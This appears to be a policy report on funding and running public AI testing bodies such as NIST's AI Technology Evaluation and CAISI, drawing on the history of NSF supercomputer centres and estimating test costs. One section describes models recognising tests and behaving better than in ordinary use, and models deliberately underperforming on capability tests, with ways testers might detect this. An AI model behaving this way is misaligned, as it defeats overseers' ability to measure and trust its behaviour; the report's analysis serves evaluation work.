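NIST's newest programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, applies the method of the face recognition tests to AI models. Outside organisations supply a dataset that nobody else can see and a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them in an isolated testbed. In July, NIST (2026) published a road map with four phases of growth, leading to hundreds of tasks and datasets. NIST plans to publish each model's name and score with a measure of uncertainty.

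The programme started with three tests, all of which require a model to interpret images. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials in each, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists the scores of an unnamed "example model", the only model with results at launch.

| Field | What the model has to do | Trials | Score of the example model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum devices | Judge whether an image shows one quantum dot (a tiny structure that traps electrons), two or none | 641 | Mean squared error of 0.27 |
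| Genetics | Decide whether software has correctly identified the variants in a piece of human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate of 0.56 |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost of 0.07 |

The genetics score is the easiest to interpret. It averages the rate at which the model accepts wrong variants and the rate at which it rejects correct ones, so a coin toss would score about 0.5. The example model did slightly worse, and the margin of error (0.549 to 0.572) is too small to explain the difference. This result would be important to a laboratory considering the model for checking genetic data, and the model's developer could not have prepared for the questions.

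The tests cover little of what a government would want to know about a frontier model. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described the programme as focused on safety analysis, but the first three tasks measure how accurately a model reads images. They do not measure whether it can break into a computer, help someone make a weapon, resist attempts to get around its safeguards or behave well during a long piece of work. Taking part is voluntary, so developers can release a model without submitting it first. NIST's *FAQs* warn that performance on these tasks may not carry over to new tasks and data, though the agency hopes that some generalisation will become possible when it has many more tasks.

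Even so, the programme could be useful to CAISI, which evaluates the more dangerous capabilities. It gives NIST practice in running models on data when others have supplied both. Hospitals or fire services may also know far better than a testing body which questions matter in their work.

### Keeping the questions secret

NIST has been able to run its face recognition tests for so long partly because developers never see the photographs, the task stays the same, and agencies that buy the software want the results. All three conditions are harder to meet with frontier models.

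For face recognition tests, developers send their software to NIST, and the test photographs stay there. Closed frontier models usually stay with the developer, so an outside tester has to send its questions to the developer's computers, where the developer can record them. A contract can forbid the developer to train on the questions, but the tester can't easily check whether it has. The AI Technology Evaluation avoids this problem if a developer submits the model itself, but the developer of a closed model would then have to let the parameters, often its most valuable asset, leave its control.

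A testing body that has to send its questions to developers could retire each question once a developer has seen it, or give each developer a different sample. Either way, it would need a much larger stock of questions than NIST's experience with face recognition might suggest. In the example of the 200 hidden flaws, suppose the body sends each of four developers only 50 of the programs. If a model solves 55% of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with 7 points for the full 200. A test with the smaller sample could easily miss a real improvement between one model and the next.

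### Tests that go stale

NIST tests whether face recognition software can tell if two photographs show the same person. That question has a definite answer and is as useful now as it was in 2000. NIST can make the task harder with blurrier pictures or larger collections without changing what the test measures. Tests of frontier models stop being useful much sooner, as SuperGLUE did.

Once the best models find nearly all of the 200 hidden flaws, the staff can write harder programs, but the new scores will not be comparable with the old ones. A model that solves 80 of the new programs may be more capable than one that solved 190 of the old ones. To relate the two sets of scores, the staff have to run some of the same models on both tests. If an older model solves 150 of the old programs and 40 of the new ones, comparing its two scores gives a rough estimate of how much harder the new test is.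 Using several such models would give a better estimate.

Older models can serve as reference points only while they remain available, and developers retire models when they bring out new ones. A testing body should therefore negotiate continued access to a few retired models or use open-weight models, since anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it again in five years.

A result can also become outdated because the product changes. NIST's face recognition agreement requires a stable version of the software, but not necessarily one that the company sells, so a buyer may get something different from what NIST tested. AI models carry the same risk because a developer can change a model's instructions or safeguards after release and keep its name. The testing body would need to record exactly which version it tested, then repeat a small part of the test through an ordinary customer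 account.

### Models that recognise a test

Detecting a NIST test would do little to improve a face recognition algorithm's score, because the algorithm would still have to match the faces correctly. The same is true of many tests of what an AI model can do, since a model can't fake finding a flaw that it is unable to find. Tests of how a model behaves are more vulnerable, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Frontier models sometimes write, in their reasoning before an answer, that a task looks like a test.

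Car makers have exploited the same weakness on purpose. Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when the software detected an official test. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, as American regulators announced in 2015. University researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during normal driving. Training that rewards good behaviour in test-like situations could produce the same effect in an AI model by accident.

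The size of the error is easy to calculate if one knows how often the model recognises a test. Let p be the share of ordinary tasks in which the model misbehaves, and r the share of tests that it recognises and in which it therefore behaves well. If it acts normally in the other tests, the rate that testers measure is

m = p(1 − r)

A model that misbehaves in 4% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 75% of tests and behaves well in those, will appear to misbehave in only 1%. If its successor misbehaves just as often in ordinary tasks but recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.4%. The testers would report that the new model was safer, when it had only become better at recognising tests. They cannot easily correct for this, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, which makes the share of tests it recognises hard to measure.

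A model is less likely to recognize a test if testers build it from real work instead of invented scenarios. Testers can also compare the results with records of how the model behaves for customers, much as the university researchers compared laboratory results with road results. The developer of a closed model holds those records, so this check also depends on the developer's cooperation.

Capability tests have a related weakness, because a model could deliberately perform below its ability. Testers can partly check for this by retraining the model on similar tasks, since a score that jumps after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability. They can retrain an open-weight model themselves, but they again need the developer's help with a closed one.

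### Buyers who insist on the results

NIST's face recognition tests are voluntary, but developers have good reason to enter them. Customs and Border Protection relies on NIST's evaluations of the algorithms it uses to identify travellers, FedScoop reported, and a company that wants to sell to such an agency would struggle to explain why it had not taken part. The pressure is stronger for encryption products because federal agencies must use validated ones. Most of industry's work in the wind tunnels was for the military, which received the data from the projects it sponsored.

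No comparable buyer yet requires developers to take part in the AI Technology Evaluation or CAISI's voluntary agreements. The government could become one by refusing to buy a frontier model without a recent public test, and large companies or insurers could ask for the same. Such a rule would probably be less effective than it is for encryption, since a developer with enough private customers could give up federal sales if it disliked the terms. It also wouldn't cover models that a developer only uses internally, because nobody buys them.

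## Paying for a facility beyond its first grant

The federal government has funded shared scientific computers for four decades, but not always at the same centres. NSF chose five centres in 1985 and 1986. Princeton lost its funding in 1990, and Cornell and Pittsburgh lost theirs in 1997, though Pittsburgh won funding again in 2000. Only Illinois and San Diego kept their funding in every round.

When a centre lost its funding, the researchers who used it could apply for time at another, but NSF's continued spending on computers in another state did little to help the centre's staff. A public testing body would probably be a single organisation, as CAISI is, so its founders should look at what happened to individual centres.

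### The first awards and what came after

In May 1985 *Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, printed the planned sums for the first four centres. The table compares them with some later awards. The last column converts the yearly sums to 2024 dollars, using the consumer price index for the year each award was announced. This slightly overstates the value of the longer awards, because inflation reduced what their later instalments could buy.

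| Year | Recipient | NSF money, as planned or announced | Per year | Per year in 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Princeton | $75 million over five years | $15 million | $44 million |
| 1985 | San Diego | $65 million over five years | $13 million | $38 million |
| 1985 | Illinois | $45 million over five years | $9 million | $26 million |
| 1985 | Cornell | $25 million over five years | $5 million | $15 million |
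| 1989 | Cornell, Illinois, Pittsburgh and San Diego, each | Up to $14 million a year for five years | $14 million | $35 million |
| 1997 | Illinois and San Diego partnerships, together | About $65 million a year | $65 million | $127 million |
| 1997 | Pittsburgh, phase-out money | $11 million over two years | $5.5 million | $11 million |
| 2000 | Pittsburgh, new machine | $45 million over three years | $15 million | $27 million |
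| 2026 | San Diego with Texas, NAIRR operations | $35 million over five years | $7 million | Not converted |

NSF never covered the centres' full costs. Other funders of the centres at Princeton, San Diego and Illinois promised about 65 cents for every dollar from NSF. Illinois expected $15 million to $20 million from its state government alone. By the mid-1990s the centres' total budgets were about twice their core NSF grants, according to NSF's 1995 task force. Computer makers were the largest of the other contributors, providing discounts, equipment, software and seconded staff worth between 34% and 57% of NSF's share, depending on the year.

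The task force welcomed this money but wanted NSF to supply at least half of the total, so that other funders would not pull the centres away from their main purpose. It also doubted that the centres could keep raising as much from other sources, especially in cash.

### How Princeton lost its centre

The John von Neumann Center, near Princeton, had the largest of the first awards and lasted the shortest time. A consortium of twelve universities managed it. The centre planned to start with a Control Data Corporation Cyber 205 and then move to the ETA-10, a faster machine that ETA Systems, a Control Data subsidiary, was still developing. NSF encouraged this plan despite the high risk. ETA had also promised part of the centre's budget, so the centre depended on one young company for both its machine and some of its money.

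Control Data shut down its subsidiary ETA in April 1989, after ETA had lost more than $100 million in a year, Anderson reported in *Shutdown Of Supercomputer Firm Imperils Princeton Installation*. A month later NSF renewed the other four centres for five years and raised their funding from an average of $10 million a year to as much as $14 million. It put off a decision on Princeton, according to NSF's *National Science Foundation Funding Keeps Supercomputer Centers At Leading Edge Of Technology* (1989), and turned Princeton down in October.

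The centre's director, Doyle Knight, explained NSF's reasons in a memo to users, which Saroff (1989) posted online as *JvNC and NSF*. The ETA-10 had made the centre unique, and NSF didn't need another centre with a Cray. NSF also thought four centres provided enough capacity. Most of the consortium's members outside New Jersey had also declined to commit to upgrading a Cray Y-MP, apparently the machine meant to replace the ETA-10.

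Knight replied that a national centre was more than its machine and that more centres were needed to meet the demand for computing. He complained that NSF had not judged any other centre by which partners shared its costs. He asked users to write to NSF and suggested they take their concerns to Congress, but the centre still lost its funding.

A computing centre could survive the failure of its supplier. Florida State University had also bought an ETA-10, and workers had finished installing the newest version only a week before ETA closed. Bauer (1991), in *Florida State University replace ETA-10 with Cray YMP*, describes how the university, Control Data and Cray Research agreed to swap it for a Cray. The ETA-10 ran until March 1990. Princeton could presumably have changed machines too, but neither NSF nor most of the partner universities would pay for a new one.

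NSF could keep the money in the programme after the loss of one centre. That centre had asked for $70 million over five years, and NSF officials were already discussing other uses for an equivalent sum, as Anderson reported in *NSF Supercomputer Program Looks Beyond Princeton Recall*. They could expand the four remaining centres, support state-sponsored centres, or start a new centre with a different kind of computer.

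### Competing for a place again

By 1994 NSF had to decide whether the four remaining centres should continue, and on what terms. It normally gives a research centre an end date, but it sets none for a facility such as a telescope or a magnet laboratory, because scientists will still need the instrument. It reviews the facility and may put its management out to competition.

The supercomputer centres were mainly facilities, but they also did research, since their staff had to help develop the technology they ran. A testing body would also combine the two, repeating tests on each new model while working on better methods. If its founders classed it as a research centre, they might give it an end date without deciding that the need for testing would end.

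NSF's task force saw good arguments for and against regular competition. Competition keeps centres effective, and a supercomputer is easier to relocate than a telescope because it will soon need replacing anyway. But much of a centre's value lies in its staff, who are hard to replace or move. Two earlier reviews had recommended renewing all four centres without a competition, but the first had assumed that Congress would double the budget for high-performance computing within five years. By 1994 it clearly would not.

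The task force recommended a new competition for five-year awards, which NSF could extend for another five years without a full competition if reviews went well. It warned that without more money there would be fewer leading sites. NSF held the competition, taking preliminary proposals in April 1996 and final ones by September. Expert panels and NSF officials then visited four of the six finalists (NSF 1997). In March 1997, NSF announced that Illinois and San Diego had won. The San Diego Supercomputer Center reported that the awards were for five years, as recommended.

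The Pittsburgh supercomputing centre lost $15 million a year in NSF funding, about half its operating budget. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Supercomputing Center to continue despite NSF funding cut* (1997), NSF officials had suggested a merger with Illinois, but the centre's two host universities refused because Illinois wanted to cut the staff and take the computers. On the day of the decision, the centre received 256 new processors that would raise its main machine's peak speed to 375 billion calculations per second. It had about 90 professional employees and had already promised researchers machine time for the next twelve months.

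The heads of the two universities said that Pittsburgh had given the heaviest users about as much computing as the other three centres combined. If they were right, a lack of computing power was not why Pittsburgh lost the competition. NSF's director, Neal Lane, explained that the new programme was about more than faster computers. NSF now wanted broad partnerships and educational work, down to primary schools. A testing body that does its original job well could also lose a competition if its sponsor's priorities change.

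Pittsburgh stayed open partly because NSF granted it $11 million over two years to soften the loss and the host universities promised to look for other money. State funding was less certain. The state had given $1.5 million that year, and the governor proposed nothing for the next, but the state House then voted for $2 million. In August 2000 Pittsburgh won another national competition and received $45 million over three years for a much larger machine, according to NSF (2000).

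Pittsburgh could keep its specialist team through the three-and-a-half-year wait because it had other funders, including several federal agencies. A testing body funded entirely by one line in an appropriations bill would have to dismiss its staff much sooner.

### Machines that soon need replacing

The machine that Pittsburgh won in 2000 was expected to reach a peak speed of 6 trillion operations per second by the end of 2001. This was sixteen times the speed of the enlarged 1997 machine, which had been among the fastest available to academics at the time. If a centre kept the same computer for five years, researchers with the hardest problems would want to go elsewhere, even if the computer still worked.

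Core funding for the partnerships NSF created in 1997 never covered more than one generation of computer, according to *Revolutionizing Science and Engineering Through Cyberinfrastructure*, a 2003 report by an NSF advisory panel. Managers had to choose between serving the researchers who relied on the current machine and preparing for the next one. The panel wanted NSF to guarantee stable funding to Illinois, San Diego and Pittsburgh for the rest of the programme's ten-year life, and to hold another competition only after that.

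Competitions continued, and *Future Directions for NSF Advanced Computing Infrastructure* (2016) criticised how NSF ran them. The report, from the National Academies, a private body that advises the US government on science, found that contests every two to five years discouraged centres from working together and rewarded proposals designed to win. Applicants had a reason to offer new and sometimes unproven machines that brought the manufacturer good publicity, although most researchers needed reliable ones. An unproven machine had caused problems at the von Neumann centre nearly thirty years earlier.

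The committee was also concerned about staff, because their experience of running such systems stays useful for decades, while hardware lasts a few years. Even a short gap in their funding can waste years of training. One of the committee's suggestions was to make a centre an FFRDC, a research centre that a contractor runs for the government under a long-term arrangement.

Suppose a founder gives a new testing body $100 million. It spends $50 million on computers that will be useful for five years, and $10 million a year on staff and everything else. After five years it has no money, ageing computers and a group of experienced testers whom companies would like to hire. It needs $20 million a year to carry on at the same size. If the next computers cost twice as much, it needs $30 million a year.

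Renting computers would spread the cost but not remove it. Test material also becomes less useful as it is used, as the example of the 200 hidden flaws showed. A grant that pays for only one set of tests, much like a grant for a single supercomputer, therefore leaves the replacement unfunded.

### Why the programmes outlived single centres

NSF's programmes survived partly because NSF could drop a centre. When the budget was too small for four leading sites, NSF kept two and gave them the whole $65 million. Most users were not abandoned, because the four centres had already begun to share machines and allocate time jointly. Each new programme also had a wider purpose than the last, which gave NSF something new to offer Congress.

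The user base was also wide. The National Academies reported in 2016 that about half of the time NSF's main sharing programme allocated in the mid-2010s went to researchers whom NSF did not fund, and 14% supported work paid for by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The programme was harder to do without than any single centre, because a large cut would have hurt medical researchers and the NIH as well as NSF's own grant holders.

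Host universities and states accepted losses on the machines in return for prestige and an advantage for their own researchers. In 2016, before the current AI boom, the National Academies found that hosts were becoming less willing to do this because a leading system had come to cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

Members of Congress defended centres in their own states, with mixed results. When NSF gave the Minnesota Supercomputer Center, which was not one of the five, two days' notice that its money would stop, the state's delegation fought to restore it, as Dawson reported in *Minnesota Center Loses NSF Funds*. After the 1997 competition, the House raised concerns about the transition money for Cornell and Pittsburgh and added $5 million, according to College and Research Libraries News. Neither centre got its place back that way. Congress had much more effect in the programme's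 first year, when it doubled NSF's request and no centre had yet lost its place. Local politics seems to have done more to enlarge the programme and cushion closures than to reverse decisions about individual centres.

### Laboratories with a standing mission

The Energy Department's computing centres had a steadier history. The fusion centre of 1974 changed its location and widened its purpose, but it did not have to win an open competition between universities every five years to keep its place. Officials at several agencies explained the difference to NSF's task force in 1995. Some said they would keep paying for centres devoted to their own agency's mission, because computing was important to that mission and clearly affordable within the agency's budget. They were much less willing to make long-term commitments to centres shared between agencies while their budgets were uncertain.

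An agency that studies fusion or maintains nuclear weapons needs large computers for its own work. If it closes its computing centre, it has to find the computing somewhere else. NSF mostly pays for other people's research, so its officials could always ask whether the same money would do more good as ordinary grants. Critics of the supercomputer centres regularly asked this.

CAISI is part of NIST, which has measured things for government and industry for more than a century. That standing mission may protect CAISI better than a five-year grant to a university would. But NIST could do nearly all of its other work without CAISI. CAISI would be better protected if another agency needed the test results for its own duties, such as deciding which models its staff may use on sensitive work.

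### Public money for AI in 2026

The National Academies returned to shared computing in 2026 with *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*. They found that hardware costs and the number of researchers who rely on shared systems were both rising quickly, and that public investment was not keeping up. They advised NSF to form partnerships with other agencies and with suppliers, and to concentrate on what researchers need most and cannot get from their own institutions.

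NAIRR, NSF's programme for AI researchers, already depends on such partnerships. The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF says more than 25 private-sector partners contributed to it, including large technology companies and non-profit organisations. In September 2026, as a step towards making the programme permanent, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

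Bruch (2026) writes in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* that the operations centre will coordinate the organisations that supply resources, build a single website for applying and getting access, train users and help them with problems. The award of $7 million a year pays for staff rather than computers. The staff connect researchers to machines that other programmes, agencies and companies own.

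This is a cheap way to reach many researchers, and San Diego and Texas have decades of experience. But if a few large companies decided they needed their chips for their own customers, the operations centre would have less to offer and no money to replace what it lost. The supercomputer makers of the 1980s had a commercial reason to keep helping, because academic users told them what was wrong with their machines and might influence other buyers. AI companies also gain from having researchers learn their tools, but they have more profitable uses for scarce chips than the makers of the Cray had for their machines.

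CAISI is small by any of these standards. The 2026 appropriations act gave the centre up to $10 million. ABC News put this at about an eighth of the budget of the centre's British counterpart, which implies roughly $80 million for the British body. NSF gave each supercomputer centre an average of $10 million a year in the late 1980s, when that sum was worth nearly three times as much. The president did not sign the 2026 act until January, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

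Congress has considered giving CAISI more money. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, more than the British budget. He withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. The committee's chairman also favoured a larger sum but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill.

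An authorisation permits Congress to spend up to a certain amount, but the money comes from separate annual appropriations, which are often smaller. If the bill became law unchanged, it would authorise $120 million over six years, but CAISI could still receive $10 million or less in any of those years.

The 2027 appropriations were late. On 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate's bill for the Commerce Department and NSF was still a committee draft, according to the date printed on the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026). The committee expressed support for AI research at both NSF and NIST in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. But a committee can support AI research and still give AI testing a small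 budget. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House's senior science adviser expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027.

The same House committee voted 29 to 0 to approve a bill that would put NAIRR into law. Obernolte is also working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a larger draft bill that would cover CAISI, NAIRR, safety rules for frontier models, and a ban on many state AI laws. Being part of a large package can help a small agency get through Congress, but members who want to fund testing may oppose this one because it would override their own states' laws.

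### Who would defend a testing body's budget

Members of both parties supported CAISI in the committee votes without thousands of scientists asking them to. This is some evidence that a testing body can win support even if its beneficiaries don't know who they are. But the members have not yet shown how much they would pay for it. The NSF centres had both congressional support and users who would notice within a day if a machine stopped running.

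A testing body like CAISI has few such users. A few government offices read its confidential reports, and the public reads whatever it publishes. If it tested half as many models next year, most people who rely on those models would not find out. Budget officials could cut its funding with little protest, whereas researchers at Pittsburgh had already booked machine time for the coming year.

It also lacks the hosts and suppliers who covered about half the cost of the NSF centres. A federal office has no university to lend it a building and no governor hoping to attract researchers to the state. Its natural suppliers are the companies that own large numbers of AI chips, and several of them also develop the models it tests. A manufacturer that gave Pittsburgh a discount wanted the centre to succeed, and a developer that gives a testing body free computing may want the same until the body publishes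 a bad result about its model. The developer could then withdraw its help just when the testers needed to repeat the work.

Fees would not fill the gap. Companies that joined the NSF centres' affiliate schemes provided only about 5% of the centres' total budgets. Developers could pay more for tests if the law or a large buyer required them, but developers who test voluntarily can stop.

The founders of a testing body could create some of the missing support. They could lend computers and testing tools to university teams, who would then have a reason to defend the budget. They could ask agencies that rely on the results to pay part of the cost, though the 1995 task force found agencies reluctant to promise such payments. They could also pay staff from a longer award than the one that buys computers, and write two years of phase-out money into the original agreement. Pittsburgh's experience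 suggests that phase-out money is worth including, because it costs little unless the sponsor withdraws and gives a team time to find another.

Spreading work across many institutions wins supporters, but it can make a program hard to change and leave each institution with little money. The panel that advised NSF in 2003 said the partnerships of 1997 had promised work to so many institutions that managers found it hard to stop weak projects or bring in new partners. In 2016 the National Academies warned against spreading limited money over many small efforts and urged NSF to do a few things extremely well. If Congress provided the full $20 million a year and CAISI shared it equally among ten laboratories in different states, twenty senators would have a reason to protect the budget, but each laboratory would get $2 million a year, a fifth of what CAISI has now.

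## Estimating how much computing a testing body needs

CAISI's $10 million a year has to cover staff, test material and computing. The NSF centres are a poor guide to how much of that should go on computing, because they mainly provided machine time. A testing body needs a lot of computing for some jobs and hardly any for others.

| Job | Where the model runs | What the testing body has to provide |
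|---|---|---|
| Testing a closed model | The developer's servers | Ordinary computers for the test environment, and money for each use of the model |
| Testing an open-weight model | Machines that the body owns, borrows or rents | Enough GPUs to hold the whole model in memory |
| Inspecting or retraining a model | The same machines, if the body has the parameters | For full retraining, many times as much memory |

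When staff test a closed model, they still run the program with a hidden flaw or the imitation company network on their own computers. A supercomputer would not help them because they have no copy of the model to run on it.

An open-weight model has to fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). A compressed version that stores each parameter in one byte takes up 753 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the model with room left for the text being processed.

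Retraining takes more memory because the machine must also store how each parameter is changing. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter, or about 12,000 gigabytes for GLM-5.2, which would fill eleven of those servers. Methods that train only a small addition to the model need far less. Inspecting a model's internal calculations may take little more memory than running it, but researchers still need access to the parameters.

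### The price of a test

AI models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Developers charge by the million tokens, so the cost of testing a closed model depends mainly on how many tokens the model reads and writes.

If a testing body gave a model 10 attempts at each of 500 tasks, it would run 5,000 attempts. At 2 million tokens per attempt, the test would use 10 billion tokens and cost $100,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the same test would cost $5 million, half of CAISI's annual budget.

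Actual prices depend on how the model uses the tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. The price falls to $0.20 per million for tokens that the model has already read and the company has stored temporarily in a cache.

The cache makes a large difference when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with software tools. At each step, the testers' software sends the model the whole record of its work so far, so most of the tokens are repeats. Suppose that 96% of the tokens come from the cache, 3% are new text for the model to read and 1% are the model's own output. Ignoring any charge for storing text in the cache, a million tokens then cost

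0.96 × $0.20 + 0.03 × $8 + 0.01 × $40 = $0.83

Without the cache, they would cost $8.32, ten times as much.

| Price used | Per million tokens | 5,000 attempts at 2 million tokens | 5,000 attempts at 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | $10 | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, no cache | $8.32 | $83,200 | $4.2 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 96% from the cache | $0.83 | $8,300 | $416,000 |

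The 96% is an assumption, and shorter attempts would probably repeat less text. But for long attempts, the result is close to what British testers paid. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's counterpart, tests models by having them attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. An attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with two earlier Anthropic models, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At the developers' advertised prices, the same attempt would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

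Testers can sometimes pay less by letting requests wait. Anthropic's price list for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, offers batch processing at half price. This suits a list of separate questions better than an agent, which needs the result of each step before it can take the next. On the same list, processing only in the United States, which a government body might have to require, costs 10% more.

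Published tests are also much smaller than the illustrative one. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so a model could use at most 875 million tokens. Ten attempts at the corporate network used up to a billion tokens, which comes to $850 at $85 per attempt. A testing body with CAISI's budget can easily afford tests of this size.

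The cost becomes a problem when a body runs long tests on many models. Testing eight models a year in three fields, at $416,000 per test, would cost $10 million, CAISI's entire budget. If the staff rewrote their instructions after a disappointing first run, as in the example of the 200 hidden flaws, they would have to pay for the test again. The same 24 tests would cost about $200,000 a year in the 2-million-token version.

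But a body that always chose the cheap version could miss dangerous abilities. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gave Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, ten attempts at attacking the corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack once within the limit of 100 million tokens. With a lower limit, the testers might have reported that it never succeeded. A criminal who can afford one attempt at $85 can probably afford ten, so testers should base the limit on what an attacker might spend and publish the limit with the score.

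### Argonne's service for running open-weight models

Most supercomputers run jobs from a batch queue. A researcher submits a job, waits until enough of the machine is free, and gets the output when the job has finished. This works well for simulating a galaxy but badly for running an AI agent that needs an answer every few seconds, perhaps for hours.

Argonne National Laboratory has built a service to get around this problem. Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues (2025), in *FIRST*, describe how it works:

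1. A user sends a request in the same format that OpenAI's commercial service uses, so existing testing software needs little change.
2. A gateway checks the user's identity and looks for a machine that already has the requested model in memory.
3. If it finds one, the model answers straight away.
4. If not, the service submits a job to the ordinary queue, waits for free processors and loads the model.
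5. The model stays in memory until nobody has used it for two hours.

Users can also submit a file of requests as a single batch job, which is more efficient for large sets. In the service's first ten months, 76 users sent it 8.7 million requests, and the models generated more than 10 billion tokens. The short version of the illustrative test also uses 10 billion tokens, but that figure includes input as well as output.

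The gateway slows each answer when few people are using the service. At one request a second, the typical wait was 9.2 seconds through the gateway and 3.0 seconds for researchers who contacted the model directly. An agent taking 300 steps would lose about half an hour. Under heavy load, the gateway was faster than direct contact because it managed incoming requests better.

One research team has already used the service to compare 15 models with more than 50,000 requests. This took about 40% less time than setting up each model by hand would have. ALCF, Argonne's computing facility, points out that commercial models can change without notice, whereas a laboratory controls the models it hosts. That control would help a testing body that needs to rerun old models as reference points.

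*New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne* (Woodie, 2026) reported that by June 2026 the service offered about 35 models, with about 10 in memory at any time. The service was open to researchers at 12 Energy Department laboratories. Murat Keçeli, an Argonne scientist whose chemistry software uses the service, says that agents use so many tokens that commercial services can quickly become too expensive (Gaulin, *Argonne National Laboratory Launches Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science*).

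Memory limits what the service can run. One of its main machines, Sophia, has 24 nodes, most with 320 gigabytes of GPU memory each. The compressed GLM-5.2 would need at least three of those nodes. Fully retraining the model would take more memory than Sophia's total of 8,320 gigabytes. Argonne plans to add two newer Nvidia systems, Tara and Minerva.

Security rules are another obstacle for some tests. The service runs only functions that its administrators have registered in advance, which protects other users from malicious code. In a hacking test, the model has to write and run programs that nobody has approved. In 2025, Tanikanti and colleagues still listed letting models run their own code as future work. A testing body could run the model at Argonne and keep the network under attack on separate, isolated computers. It would still need permission from the laboratory, which might not want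 a model practising break-ins from its machines.

### The Energy Department's testbeds

Seven national laboratories have dedicated AI testbeds, ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes, according to the Department of Energy (DOE). DOE built many of them to try out new chips before buying large machines, but its teams also use testbeds to attack AI models and look for weaknesses. Some are open to outside researchers, and others handle classified data. Testing whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon would require a classified system, because the correct answers are secret.

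Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, runs Mjölnir, a more specialised testbed for the energy industry. CESER (2026), the department's office for energy cybersecurity, announced it in April. A utility might upload a model it uses to manage the grid, and the testbed attacks the model to measure how likely it is to behave unsafely or leak private data. The utility can also compare several models before choosing one. The companies that upload models want to know about the faults, like the aircraft makers that booked NASA's wind tunnels.

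In July, CESER (2026) announced an extension called Stormbreaker for language models and agents. Users can change one part of the set-up at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a task steadily harder until the model fails. Both methods provide more information than a single score, but they multiply the computing needed. Testing every combination of four sets of instructions and three sets of tools takes twelve runs instead of one.

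Staff time can be a tighter limit than machine time. Begoli, a researcher at CAISER, an AI security centre at Oak Ridge, said people take "months and months" to assess a system that an agency may want to deploy within a month. The centre was preparing a tool called Photon to evaluate large numbers of models, according to GovCIO Media's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*.

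### CAISI's tests of Chinese open-weight models

CAISI has tested a series of Chinese models without a supercomputer. For GLM-5.2, it downloaded the parameters from a public website and ran the model on its own cloud-based servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It didn't use the developer's service, which could have given different results, especially in tests of safeguards. CAISI tested American models through their developers' services.

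The staff took several steps to make the comparison fair. They reproduced some of the developer's published scores to check that they had set up the model correctly. They also used the developer's recommended instructions for mathematics problems, without which the model scored 5% to 10% lower. For capability tests, they used versions of the leading American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

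They also gave each model the same token budget within a test. CAISI counts each token the model writes as 1. Each token it reads, including repeats, adds 0.02, and each new token it reads adds another 0.23. The budget for the main hacking test was 1 million of these weighted tokens per attempt. With the mix of tokens in the cost example, that is about 27 million ordinary tokens, or $23 at the current price of Claude Fable 5.2. One attempt at each of the test's 285 challenges would cost up to about $6,500.

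CAISI combines the results of many tests with a method from educational testing. It gives each model i a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, then finds the values that best fit the results. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

so a model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts capability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that the DeepSeek model solved 20% of the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 78% of the time. The method also lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, as long as enough models and tasks overlap.

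The series began in 2025 with DeepSeek's earlier models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they were behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The table shows the main results since then, including the joint test with UK AISI.

| Published | Chinese model | Result in a hacking test | American result | Overall capability |
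|---|---|---|---|---|
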